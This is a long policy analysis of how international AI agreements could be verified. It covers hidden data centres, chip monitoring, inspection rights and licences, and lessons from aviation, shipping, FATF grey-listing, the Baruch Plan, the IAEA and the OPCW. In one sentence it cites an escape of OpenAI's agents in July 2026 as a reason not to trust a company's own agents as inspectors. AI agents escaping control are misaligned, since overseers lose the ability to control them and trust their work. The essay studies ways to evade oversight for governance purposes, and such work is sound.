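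*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to look for hidden data centres. Equipment suppliers can disclose what they delivered and to whom. Satellites can photograph construction, and infrared cameras can detect heat. Inspectors can visit a facility during construction and compare it with the plans to check for concealed rooms, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. News reports and social media posts may also reveal a site.

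Most of this is possible today and works well for large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 32,000 needed to finish a 10^26 run in 90 days would use about 22 megawatts for the chips alone, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. Such a load is hard to hide from an electricity company. Sixteen chips use about 11 kilowatts, which would go unnoticed in an ordinary office building's consumption. Power use and heat are also weak evidence of a data centre's purpose, because one that answers customers' questions all day looks much like one that is training a new model.

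### Finding out what the chips are doing

The simplest evidence about a training run is the developer's own records. AI companies already save logs of their experiments and of the jobs they send to their chips, so giving inspectors read access would need no new technology. Inspectors could interview staff about why a job ran or what a project's code name means. They can also test the model, as the safety institutes already do. Tests reveal what a model can do, but they don't reliably show how much computation went into it or whether the developer has another model elsewhere.

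Developers keep the logs themselves, and a firm willing to declare only half its computation may also be willing to alter them, so inspectors would want evidence from the hardware as well. One idea, which Belfield takes from earlier work by Yonadav Shavit, is to send short cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

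Another idea is to record the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far a schematic design, that would sit on the cable between the centre's clusters and the outside world. It would capture the traffic in a way that both the owner and the inspector could trust, and the inspector could later use the record to check the owner's account of the work the clusters did.

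Checking the training data is harder still. If a rule limited the use of AI-generated text in training, inspectors could run detection software on the data the developer showed them. But they would first need to know that the model was trained on that data, and according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the methods for proving this need more research before anyone can use them.

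The same work describes a way around chip monitoring. A country could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, find a better training method, and then use it in a large run on monitored chips. The approved list in the treaty from Scher and colleagues is partly a defence against this, because an unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest secret research. The list would not help if the final training run were also secret.

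AI Frontiers maintains that a slowdown needs no new invention, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research and development. Yet the paper also considers verification likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored. These positions are mostly compatible, because registers, sales records, site visits, logs and interviews are usable now but require a state to let inspectors see almost everything. The tools still in development would let a state show less, which would reduce the risk of leaks discussed in the section on secrets. A government that wants monitoring in 2027 would therefore have to accept the more intrusive methods.

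I am more cautious than AI Frontiers about how well people with log access could detect a government's attempts to deceive them.

 

The comparison with Soviet and American inspectors who counted warheads by hand is only partly useful, because a warhead is a single object in a known place, while a forbidden experiment can be one computing job among thousands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies classifying chip activity as a core difficulty when the chips' owner is trying to mislead inspectors.

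### Why supervise developers at all?

Belfield's main practical argument is that there are few firms to supervise. He expects frontier governance to focus on five to ten companies, because frontier training takes enormous and visible infrastructure. The supply chain is also narrow. Goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the export control group for nuclear technology, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He replies to critics who say software is too intangible for nuclear-style control that training requires chips, buildings and electricity, even if the finished model is intangible.

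The argument is strong at high thresholds but much weaker at low ones. At the speed used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $210 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty from Scher and colleagues begins to require approval, takes about 7,000 chip-hours and costs about $21,000, which many universities and small companies can afford. The treaty would also cover any three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building.

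Scher and colleagues justify such a low threshold by citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after two years fewer than two chips could do what 16 chips of the same type do now, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Belfield accepts that his scenarios would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

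Another argument for direct supervision is that an assessor can learn little about a particular training run from a country's law, even a good one like country A's. An assessor who visits every few years might find a false declaration later, but a body that receives data during the run could find it in time for somebody to act. This matters most if the danger comes from training the model or using it internally, before any regulator considers its release.

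Distrust between rivals is another problem for certification. The United States would rely partly on a Chinese regulator's account of Chinese developers, and that regulator would answer to a government with an interest in their success. China would have the same problem with the American regulator. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. They don't think a neutral inspectorate would fully solve this, so their proposal would let both countries send their own inspectors and keep using their own intelligence services. Distrust is therefore also an argument against relying on international staff, although a weaker one than against relying on domestic regulators.

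### Sovereignty, staff and the need for a treaty

Direct supervision requires a state to give up more than certification does. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation, to gather privately owned chips into monitored facilities. They also note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American firms comply with the treaty on chemical weapons, so a state can subject private industry to international rules if it wants to. But chemical weapons were not the main product of the country's most valuable companies. Technical research cannot settle how much a state would give up. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which surveys methods for tracking and inspecting AI chips, explicitly excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems from its analysis.

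Staffing could also be a serious obstacle. Placing twenty resident inspectors at each of ten developers would take two hundred people, and visiting data centres would require more. The inspectors would need to understand frontier training well enough to recognise a misleading explanation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict, and AI companies already employ many of them at salaries an international organisation could hardly match.

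AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, to search the records for violations. Inspectors would then have less to read, but if they used the company's agents, they would be relying on the systems they were inspecting. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes this a plausible concern. Outside agents would be better, provided both governments trusted the supplier.

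Inspections by right and international licences would also need a binding agreement, in practice probably a treaty, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Reports and voluntary audits could start without one, which is an advantage of Belfield's slow approach. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

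The talks between the United States and China are far from establishing international monitoring or licensing of developers. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals on military AI that an American and a Chinese security expert published in September 2026. The experts wanted red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents, but neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the official dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and considers even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines unrealistic for the dialogue's next phase. By November the two governments were moving ahead with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings'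 *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*.

AI Frontiers replies that political will can appear suddenly. It cites a statement of 28 July 2026 in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the message. Supporting such work is a much smaller commitment than admitting Chinese inspectors, however. A severe accident might change minds quickly, but it might equally make each government more protective of its own laboratories.

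### The invented case under direct supervision

The developer in country A again plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 chips in country B, but declares only 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the body only collects reports, it receives the true figure from the compute provider in B, notices the mismatch and writes to both governments. It can do nothing else, so the training continues unless A or B steps in.

If the body has an audit agreement with the compute provider, it can ask to see the job records in B. The provider may answer that its contract with the developer keeps the records confidential, or that the next agreed visit is in four months, after the 90-day run will have ended.

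If the body has a right of inspection, B must admit the body's own staff. They count the chips, read the job records and calculate that the cluster will pass the declared total on about day 45. If the chips are still running on day 46, the inspectors have good evidence of a false declaration halfway through the run, but they still need B's government to order the provider to stop.

Under a licence, the developer would have had permission to use at most 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run would be unlawful in B from day 45. The body would suspend the licence, and the provider would then have to cut the developer off or commit an offence itself. Neither government would need to make a new decision first.

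The three proposals would handle the run differently. Under Belfield's proposal, A's regulator would assess the run beforehand and the agency would audit the data centre in B. If A were the United States or China, whole-lab inspectors in the developer's offices would probably see the true plan in the developer's messages and job schedules before training began. If B were a third country, they would need a separate agreement with it to enter the data centre. Under the treaty from Scher and colleagues, the run would be illegal at either size unless it received a special exemption. To get approval from the American and Chinese inspectors in B, the developer would have to declare less than 10^24 FLOP, a limit that 32,000 chips would pass in about 22 hours.

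In every version, someone in B has to switch off the machines. If the provider refuses and B's government protects it, the international body cannot enforce the licence directly, and the other members have to put pressure on B.

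## How well has certifying countries worked in aviation, shipping and finance?

No matter who checks the developers, the system will sometimes depend on countries pressuring one another. Aviation, shipping and finance have relied on such pressure for decades, and Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on them. In each industry, an international body audits governments, and someone else decides whether a country faces consequences for a poor result.

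| | Aviation | Shipping | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ICAO | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | FATF |
| What it audits | The government's oversight of airlines, airports and air traffic | The government's compliance with shipping treaties | Laws against money laundering, and how well authorities apply them |
| Who learns the result | Everyone, because ICAO publishes scores | Member states get a summary, and the audited state decides on wider release | Everyone, because the FATF publishes its reports and two lists |
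| Who imposes the cost | Governments that restrict the country's airlines | Ports that inspect and detain ships | Mostly banks and investors |

### Aviation

ICAO's auditors examine whether a government has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to oversee aviation. They work through a long list of questions in each of eight areas, including crew licensing and accident investigation. A country's score is the percentage of questions with a satisfactory answer. Anyone can compare the scores in ICAO's online tool, *USOAP Results*, named after the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme.

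A quarter of a century after ICAO began its safety oversight audits, countries' average score was 68.67 per cent, according to its *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*. Accident investigation was one of the weakest areas, averaging 56.05 per cent. In 2025 the overall average was 69 per cent, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Governments did worst at fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out regular inspections, all of which a country can fail at even if it has an excellent aviation law.

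Scores can rise quickly when a government makes an effort. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent after an ICAO mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Such missions recheck the gaps an earlier audit found, so the government knew in advance what the inspectors would look at. Oversight probably did improve, but the score doesn't measure how safe Nigerian flights are.

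ICAO cannot ban an airline, so any penalty for a bad result comes from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards. If the regulator does not, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from the United States, though often it only freezes their service at its existing level. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their American routes, but none of them, however safe, could add new ones until September 2023.

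The European Union has been more willing to distinguish between airlines. It banned all Indonesian carriers in 2007, readmitted Garuda, the national airline, and a few others in 2009, and lifted the remaining bans in 2018. Exemptions are fairer to a careful airline with a weak regulator, but they reduce the pressure on the government because its most influential airline no longer has much reason to complain.

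Some of aviation's checks bypass the foreign regulator. Trager and colleagues mention that the US Transportation Security Administration must inspect foreign airports with flights to the United States. In 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, Britain stopped its flights to and from that airport without waiting for an ICAO audit. The aviation regime that the IAIO copies therefore relies less exclusively on certifying jurisdictions than the comparison suggests.

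It is hard to tell how much safer the audits have made flying. Countries with high scores tend to be richer and have newer aircraft, so they would probably have fewer accidents anyway. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one country's record over a few years is very weak evidence. ICAO analysed the programme's effect on safety in its 2022–2024 report, but it was judging its own work. Trager and colleagues, drawing on an interview with a senior British aviation safety official, attribute much of the direct effect on safety to the combined work of national regulators, industry associations, airlines and airports. The strongest argument for the audits is that they have led some governments to repair their regulators. The evidence on how many accidents they have prevented is much weaker.

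### Shipping

A ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety. Some countries, known as flags of convenience or open registers, accept ships from owners anywhere in the world. Three of them (Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands) register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. An owner who dislikes one country's rules can move to another register, so flag states have a commercial reason to be lenient.

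The IMO, a UN agency, has audited all its member states about every seven years since 2016, but it cannot punish them. Trager and colleagues describe it as a clearing house whose findings help other governments decide how to treat a country's ships.

Port inspections are the stronger check. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a 1982 agreement among European maritime authorities that Canada later joined, inspectors board foreign ships and examine their certificates, equipment and working conditions. They can detain a ship until the owner repairs serious defects. In recent years, about 3 to 4 per cent of inspections in the Paris region have ended in detention. This rate may be quite different from the share of dangerous ships in the world fleet, because inspectors more often board ships they already consider risky.

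The port authorities add up each flag's detentions over three years and place the flag on a white, grey or black list. Ships under a poorly performing flag are likely to face more frequent inspections, and the region's ports can refuse them entry after repeated detentions. An owner therefore faces consequences for choosing a bad flag, but a well-kept ship under that flag can still pass its inspection and trade, an opportunity that an airline under a blanket ban does not have.

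Open registers are not always lax under this system. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both classic flags of convenience, have long been on the Paris white list. They rely heavily on registration fees, and owners would leave if the flag caused delays.

Port inspections work only if a ship comes to a port that inspects properly. Many of the tankers that carry sanctioned oil avoid such ports, and some sail under false flags. Testing foreign AI models before their sale would have the same weakness, because a developer that used a dangerous model only internally would never submit it for testing.

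### Finance

The FATF separates law from practice more explicitly than the other two bodies do. It rates each country on technical compliance, meaning how well its laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations. It separately rates effectiveness on the 11 outcomes that Trager and colleagues cite, such as whether authorities successfully investigate and prosecute money launderers. The FATF introduced this distinction in 2012 and 2013, and it puts more weight on effectiveness in the round of reviews that began in late 2025.

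*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how the FATF reviews a country. About five experts from other member countries, including specialists in law, finance and policing, visit for roughly ten working days. The FATF's plenary meeting discusses their report at least 27 weeks later. In the meantime, the government can comment on the draft and dispute its ratings, but the plenary makes the final decision.

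Three times a year, the FATF publishes a grey list of countries that have serious deficiencies but have promised to fix them, and a black list of countries that have not done enough. Grey-listing doesn't legally restrict any transaction, but many banks use compliance software that sorts countries by risk and changes a country's category when the FATF publishes its list. Payments to and from a grey-listed country then need extra checks, and some banks close the accounts that the country's banks use to make payments abroad.

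Lagarda and Verastegui estimated how grey-listing affects financial flows, using data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They first used machine learning to select control variables from a large set of economic indicators, and compared each country's flows around its listing with what those indicators would predict. Inflows were lower than predicted by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion. They then looked for a sudden change when the listing was published and found a drop in inflows of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The effect on outflows was smaller and less consistent.

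An earlier paper, Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), also used machine learning to select controls but found a much larger effect, with capital inflows falling by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The estimates may differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing from that of bad news that had come out during the review. They also cite a study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 that found little sign of any effect, and another, based on monthly payment records, that found listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. Grey-listing probably does cost countries money, but the estimates vary too much for any precise figure to be reliable.

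Poorer countries bear most of the cost. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of it reversed after a country left the list. They suggest that banks cut ties faster than they rebuild them, so inflows stay lower even after a country has fixed its laws. They also cite De Koker and colleagues, who found that listed countries received less official aid and multilateral lending, and Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI certifier that relied on the caution of chip makers and cloud companies could cause similar harm, because it would not control how long those companies avoided a country.

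None of this shows that the lists reduce money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui note that they measured flows through formal channels, and that some business may have moved to informal transfer systems or stablecoins (digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency), which are harder for authorities to monitor.

The effect on legislation is easier to see. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) uses a database of financial laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the countries with the weakest laws scored better than most of the leaders had in 1990. Offshore financial centres, under heavy pressure from rich countries and international organisations, had overtaken most other countries on paper. The database can't separate the effect of the FATF's lists from other pressure, including American campaigns against drugs and terrorism.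 Still, governments around the world rewrote their laws, though many people in the 1990s thought competition for capital would prevent it.

### The shell-company experiment

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Criminals use such companies to hide who controls their money. Under FATF rules, authorities must be able to find the real owner. Their ability to do so usually depends on whether the firm that sets up the company asks its customer for identification.

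In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do ask customers for identity documents. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company that would limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what identity documents he would need. Many countries keep no register of firms that sell companies, so the researchers found the firms through internet searches. Almost half of the firms were American.

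The researchers assigned the emails at random so they could compare how firms treated different customers. Some emails came from consultants in rich countries with little corruption, and others from consultants whose profiles suggested bribery or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, while others offered the firm extra money to overlook the rules.

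Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent did not ask for any. One firm told a customer with a terrorist-financing profile that it could form the company anonymously for an extra $25. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering a premium made them significantly less likely to demand certified documents.

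The most surprising result was where the compliant firms were. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed part of the same project, covering 1,639 firms in 176 countries. It counted a firm as fully compliant if the firm required certified photo identification, and as non-compliant if it required no photo identification. The OECD countries in the comparison are mostly rich.

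| Result | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant, share of all approaches | 36.5% | 13–14% | 9.6% |
| Non-compliant, share of all approaches | 4.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| No reply | 33.5% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| Less than fully compliant, share of replies | 35.5% | 51.2% | 55.6% |

Firms in tax havens were more than twice as likely to comply fully as those in OECD countries. This is partly because they replied more often, but tax havens still do best in the last row, which counts only replies. Developing countries had the lowest rate of full compliance, but their firms were less likely than those in OECD countries to offer to set up a company without photo identification.

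American firms did particularly badly. In the first round of the experiment, most did not reply, but of the 660 that did, 274 offered a company without asking for identification. The United States had done more than almost any other country to promote the rule these firms were breaking. When a journalist tried the same thing in 2012, a firm in Belize asked for identification and a firm in Delaware did not, according to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*.

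Allred and colleagues suggest that tax havens comply because they are weak states that depend heavily on selling companies, so being blacklisted would hurt them badly. A follow-up survey points to another reason, which is that firms in tax havens were more likely to know that the global standards existed. About 70 per cent of the firms surveyed did not know, even though governments had signed up to the standards and the firms were supposed to apply them.

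The experiment has limits. The researchers could only test firms with a visible website or listing, and more secretive firms may well be worse. They could not tell whether a firm that ignored an email was being careful or just busy. When they later sent the silent firms an innocuous question, fewer than 5 per cent answered, so most of the silence was probably not deliberate screening. The researchers also stopped before buying anything. But in an earlier test, Sharman had followed up with 45 firms to the last step, and none changed its requirements along the way.

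Nearly ten years later, in 2020 and 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 approaches. The share that produced an offer with no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Findley and colleagues treat this cautiously because the industry had changed and the samples differed. Still, it is hard to see any improvement, even though governments had made exposing hidden owners a priority during that time.

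One of the main reforms of that decade was the public register of company owners. Britain championed these registers, but owners declared themselves and did not have to provide proof. The British register came to include a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An unchecked register of AI training runs would have the same weakness.

### Judging firms by their country's laws

The experiment also directly tested the FATF's country ratings, because it measured what firms did. Allred and colleagues compared firms' behaviour with their countries' ratings on three relevant recommendations. On two of them, the ratings did not significantly predict whether a firm complied. On the third, which requires governments to be able to find a company's real owner, the ratings explained less than 4 per cent of the variation. *Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) describes "almost no correspondence" between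 the ratings and actual compliance.

Harsh marking explains some of this. On the recommendation that covers firms selling companies, 114 of 162 countries received the lowest mark and none received the highest. A mark shared by most countries can't do much to distinguish good firms from bad ones. The marks also predate the FATF's separate ratings for effectiveness, so the experiment doesn't show how well those newer ratings would have done.

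Better information about laws seems to help somewhat. When Findley and colleagues compared their database with results from the experiment's first round, countries with stronger laws tended to have more compliant firms, but the laws explained only about 17 per cent of the variation between countries. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 4 per cent, because country averages smooth out differences between individual firms. The most important outlier was the United States, where firms behaved much worse than the country's laws would suggest.

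The FATF's own leaders have acknowledged the problem. Findley and colleagues quote its president, Marcus Pleyer, as saying in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers took "a basic tick-box approach". In 2019 its executive secretary, David Lewis, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures that the FATF expects of banks.

A certifier that mostly reads laws would therefore probably approve some countries whose firms ignore them. It might also be too suspicious of countries with a bad reputation, as most people would have been of the tax havens. But Findley, Nielson and Sharman found near-perfect compliance in several countries that license and regulate the firms that sell companies, which the United States did not do, so their experiment doesn't count against domestic regulation as such. For AI, it may be useful to ask whether a regulator's staff regularly check developers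 and punish those that lie.

An IAIO could use the same method. The licensing scheme in the 2023 proposal requires data centres to refuse customers without a licence. The IAIO could have people pose as an unlicensed start-up, try to rent 2,000 chips from every large compute provider in a country, and count how many refused. This would cost little and would produce evidence that the regulator had not prepared. It would not work on frontier developers, because posing as a customer does not reveal how a company trains its next model.

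Even an accurate assessment of a country leaves some risk from individual firms. Suppose each of a country's ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of secretly breaking a safety rule. The expected compliance rate is 95 per cent, which a certifier would consider excellent, but the chance that at least one developer is cheating is about 40 per cent. One careless airline endangers its own passengers, but if a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, a high average compliance rate would offer little reassurance.

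### What carries over to AI

The three regimes make it plausible that an international body can audit governments without policing firms, and that governments will accept this. The regimes also suggest that the auditor doesn't need powers of its own, as long as ports, banks or other governments act on its findings.

Finance has an extra advantage that AI shares only in part. Nearly all large payments go through a bank, so the FATF's standards can make banks check their customers. The data-centre licence in the 2023 proposal would give compute providers a similar job, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that some organisations run AI on their own premises, without an intermediary. The largest developers matter most, and they increasingly build or control their own data centres, so they may have no outside provider to check them.

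AI's lack of settled standards is a bigger difference. ICAO's auditors can check whether a regulator follows rules that engineers and pilots have refined since the 1940s. For frontier AI, experts still disagree about which tests a model should pass and what a pass would prove. In Business Standard (2026), a co-chair of one of the FATF's working groups wrote that only a few jurisdictions had developed standards for regulating AI. An early IAIO could find that a country applied its rules perfectly and still not know whether the country's models were safe. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise concludes, after discussing ICAO and the IMO, that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models".

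The three regimes have also had time to improve slowly. Aviation can tolerate an average audit score of 69 per cent because aircraft makers, airlines and foreign regulators provide further protection, and because the industry learns from each accident. AI regulators would have fewer other safeguards, and they might have few accidents to learn from before a very serious one.

Aviation and finance also have far more firms to oversee than frontier AI does. ICAO has 193 member states and the FATF's standards apply in more than 180 countries, and those countries contain thousands of airlines, banks and company sellers. No international body could visit them all, which is largely why ICAO and the FATF audit governments. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, most of them in the United States and China. The kind of pressure that worked on small tax havens may not work on either country (see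 the section on powerful countries).

The small number of frontier developers also makes a regulator easier to assess in some ways. To check whether the American regulator was doing its job, a few assessors could read its complete file on every developer instead of relying on a sample. They would then know nearly as much about the developers as the regulator did, and certifying the country would be quite close to monitoring the firms.

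## How well has direct international supervision worked?

In June 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority run the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It went further than an international licence for AI developers would, because the authority would have done the dangerous work itself.

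### The Baruch Plan

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the plan would have given the International Atomic Development Authority ownership and control of all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. The authority would have licensed countries to do less dangerous work, such as running research reactors.

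International ownership was partly meant to make inspection easier. If no country may own an enrichment plant, finding one is enough to prove a violation, whereas if countries may own them for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to show that a plant is being misused, which is much harder. Baruch also wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic research, because he thought it had to understand the science to detect misuse.

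In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto penalties for a violator. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. *Time* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

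The two countries also disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while its rival still had the only nuclear weapons. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the weapons, then destroy all stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

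The Baruch Plan might have failed even with softer terms. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin already had a bomb programme and expected it to succeed. A country that thinks it can catch up has little reason to accept controls while its rival is ahead, and China could reason the same way about AI.

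### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, but it does not run their plants or license their operators.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept checks on all their nuclear material. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares its material and facilities, and sets up a national accounting system. Plant operators report to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Inspectors verify these reports by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers, taking samples, and examining the cameras and seals they left on earlier visits.

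The basic calculation is simple:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 250 kg and ends with 540 kg has 10 kg unaccounted for. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so it would want an explanation. But a large plant that processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be out by 80 kg even if nobody has stolen anything. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals to show that nobody has moved material. A register of AI chips would not have this measurement problem, since people can count chips exactly.

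Accounting also misses anything a country never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and confirmed that the declared material was there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors went only to the places Iraq had declared, and the scale of the programme did not become clear until after Iraq lost the war.

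The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an additional, voluntary agreement. Countries that sign must also report on activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol. The agency can conclude less about states without the protocol. For 31 of them, it could confirm in 2024 only that declared material remained in peaceful use, according to Energy Jobline (2025).

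North Korea shows how well inspectors can detect a false declaration. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples, and laboratory analysis showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA then asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

The inspectors had done their job in 1992, but enforcement was a political decision outside their control. When inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's 35-country board. The board can demand that the country correct the violation, withdraw the agency's technical help, and report the case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. The board reported North Korea in April 1993. In May the council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, and the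 country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

IAEA safeguards are fairly cheap. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency has somewhat fewer than 300 inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of roughly €160 million a year. One training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about as much as that annual budget at the rental prices assumed earlier, so money alone need not prevent governments from creating an AI inspectorate.

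### Why the contrast with certification is too sharp

The IAEA, often cited as the model for monitoring firms, deals mainly with states. Its inspectors enter a plant under an agreement with the government, start from the government's accounts of its nuclear material, and report a conclusion about the country. The government can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the most experienced.

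The IAEA depends heavily on the continued cooperation of the state it inspects. In late 2025, the *U.S. Statement* to the IAEA's board complained that Iran had not sent required reports on its uranium stockpiles for more than five months. In such a case, the agency still has some information from cameras and past inspections, but that information soon goes out of date.

All this makes the IAEA much like the proposed IAIO. They differ in practice because IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material themselves, so they don't have to accept the national authority's account of it. An AI body could also make its own measurements without taking over the national regulator's job.

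The countries with the most dangerous nuclear programmes are largely outside this system. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept safeguards through "voluntary offers", so they choose which civilian facilities to make available. Intrusive inspections therefore apply mostly to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which have made no comparable promise about AI.

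### Inspecting private chemical plants

Chemical weapons inspectors have more experience of private industry because they spend much of their time in ordinary commercial plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans the weapons and also covers companies that make chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

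The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects companies directly, but it too depends on domestic bodies. Each member state must have a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and passes them to the OPCW. The OPCW picks a plant and notifies the state, and national officials escort the inspectors. The notice period is 48 hours for plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals and five days for most others.

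Before the convention, chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes. The OPCW therefore lets a company cover equipment and papers unrelated to the treaty, as long as it shows in another way that it is complying. Inspectors can also run their analytical instruments in a restricted mode that compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so they can check for banned substances without learning the product's composition.

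War on the Rocks calls this separation of compliance evidence from everything else "filterability" and argues that AI monitoring would need it too. It also says that whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state is still conjecture. Chemical inspectors can look for a banned molecule's recognisable signature. No comparable signature is known for a dangerous training run, so AI inspectors would need to see more before they could rule one out.

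The OPCW inspects only a small share of chemical plants each year. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, while roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average plant about once in 20 years, though they visit riskier plants more often. This may be enough to discourage a company from producing banned chemicals year after year, but it would offer little protection against an AI training run that lasts three months.

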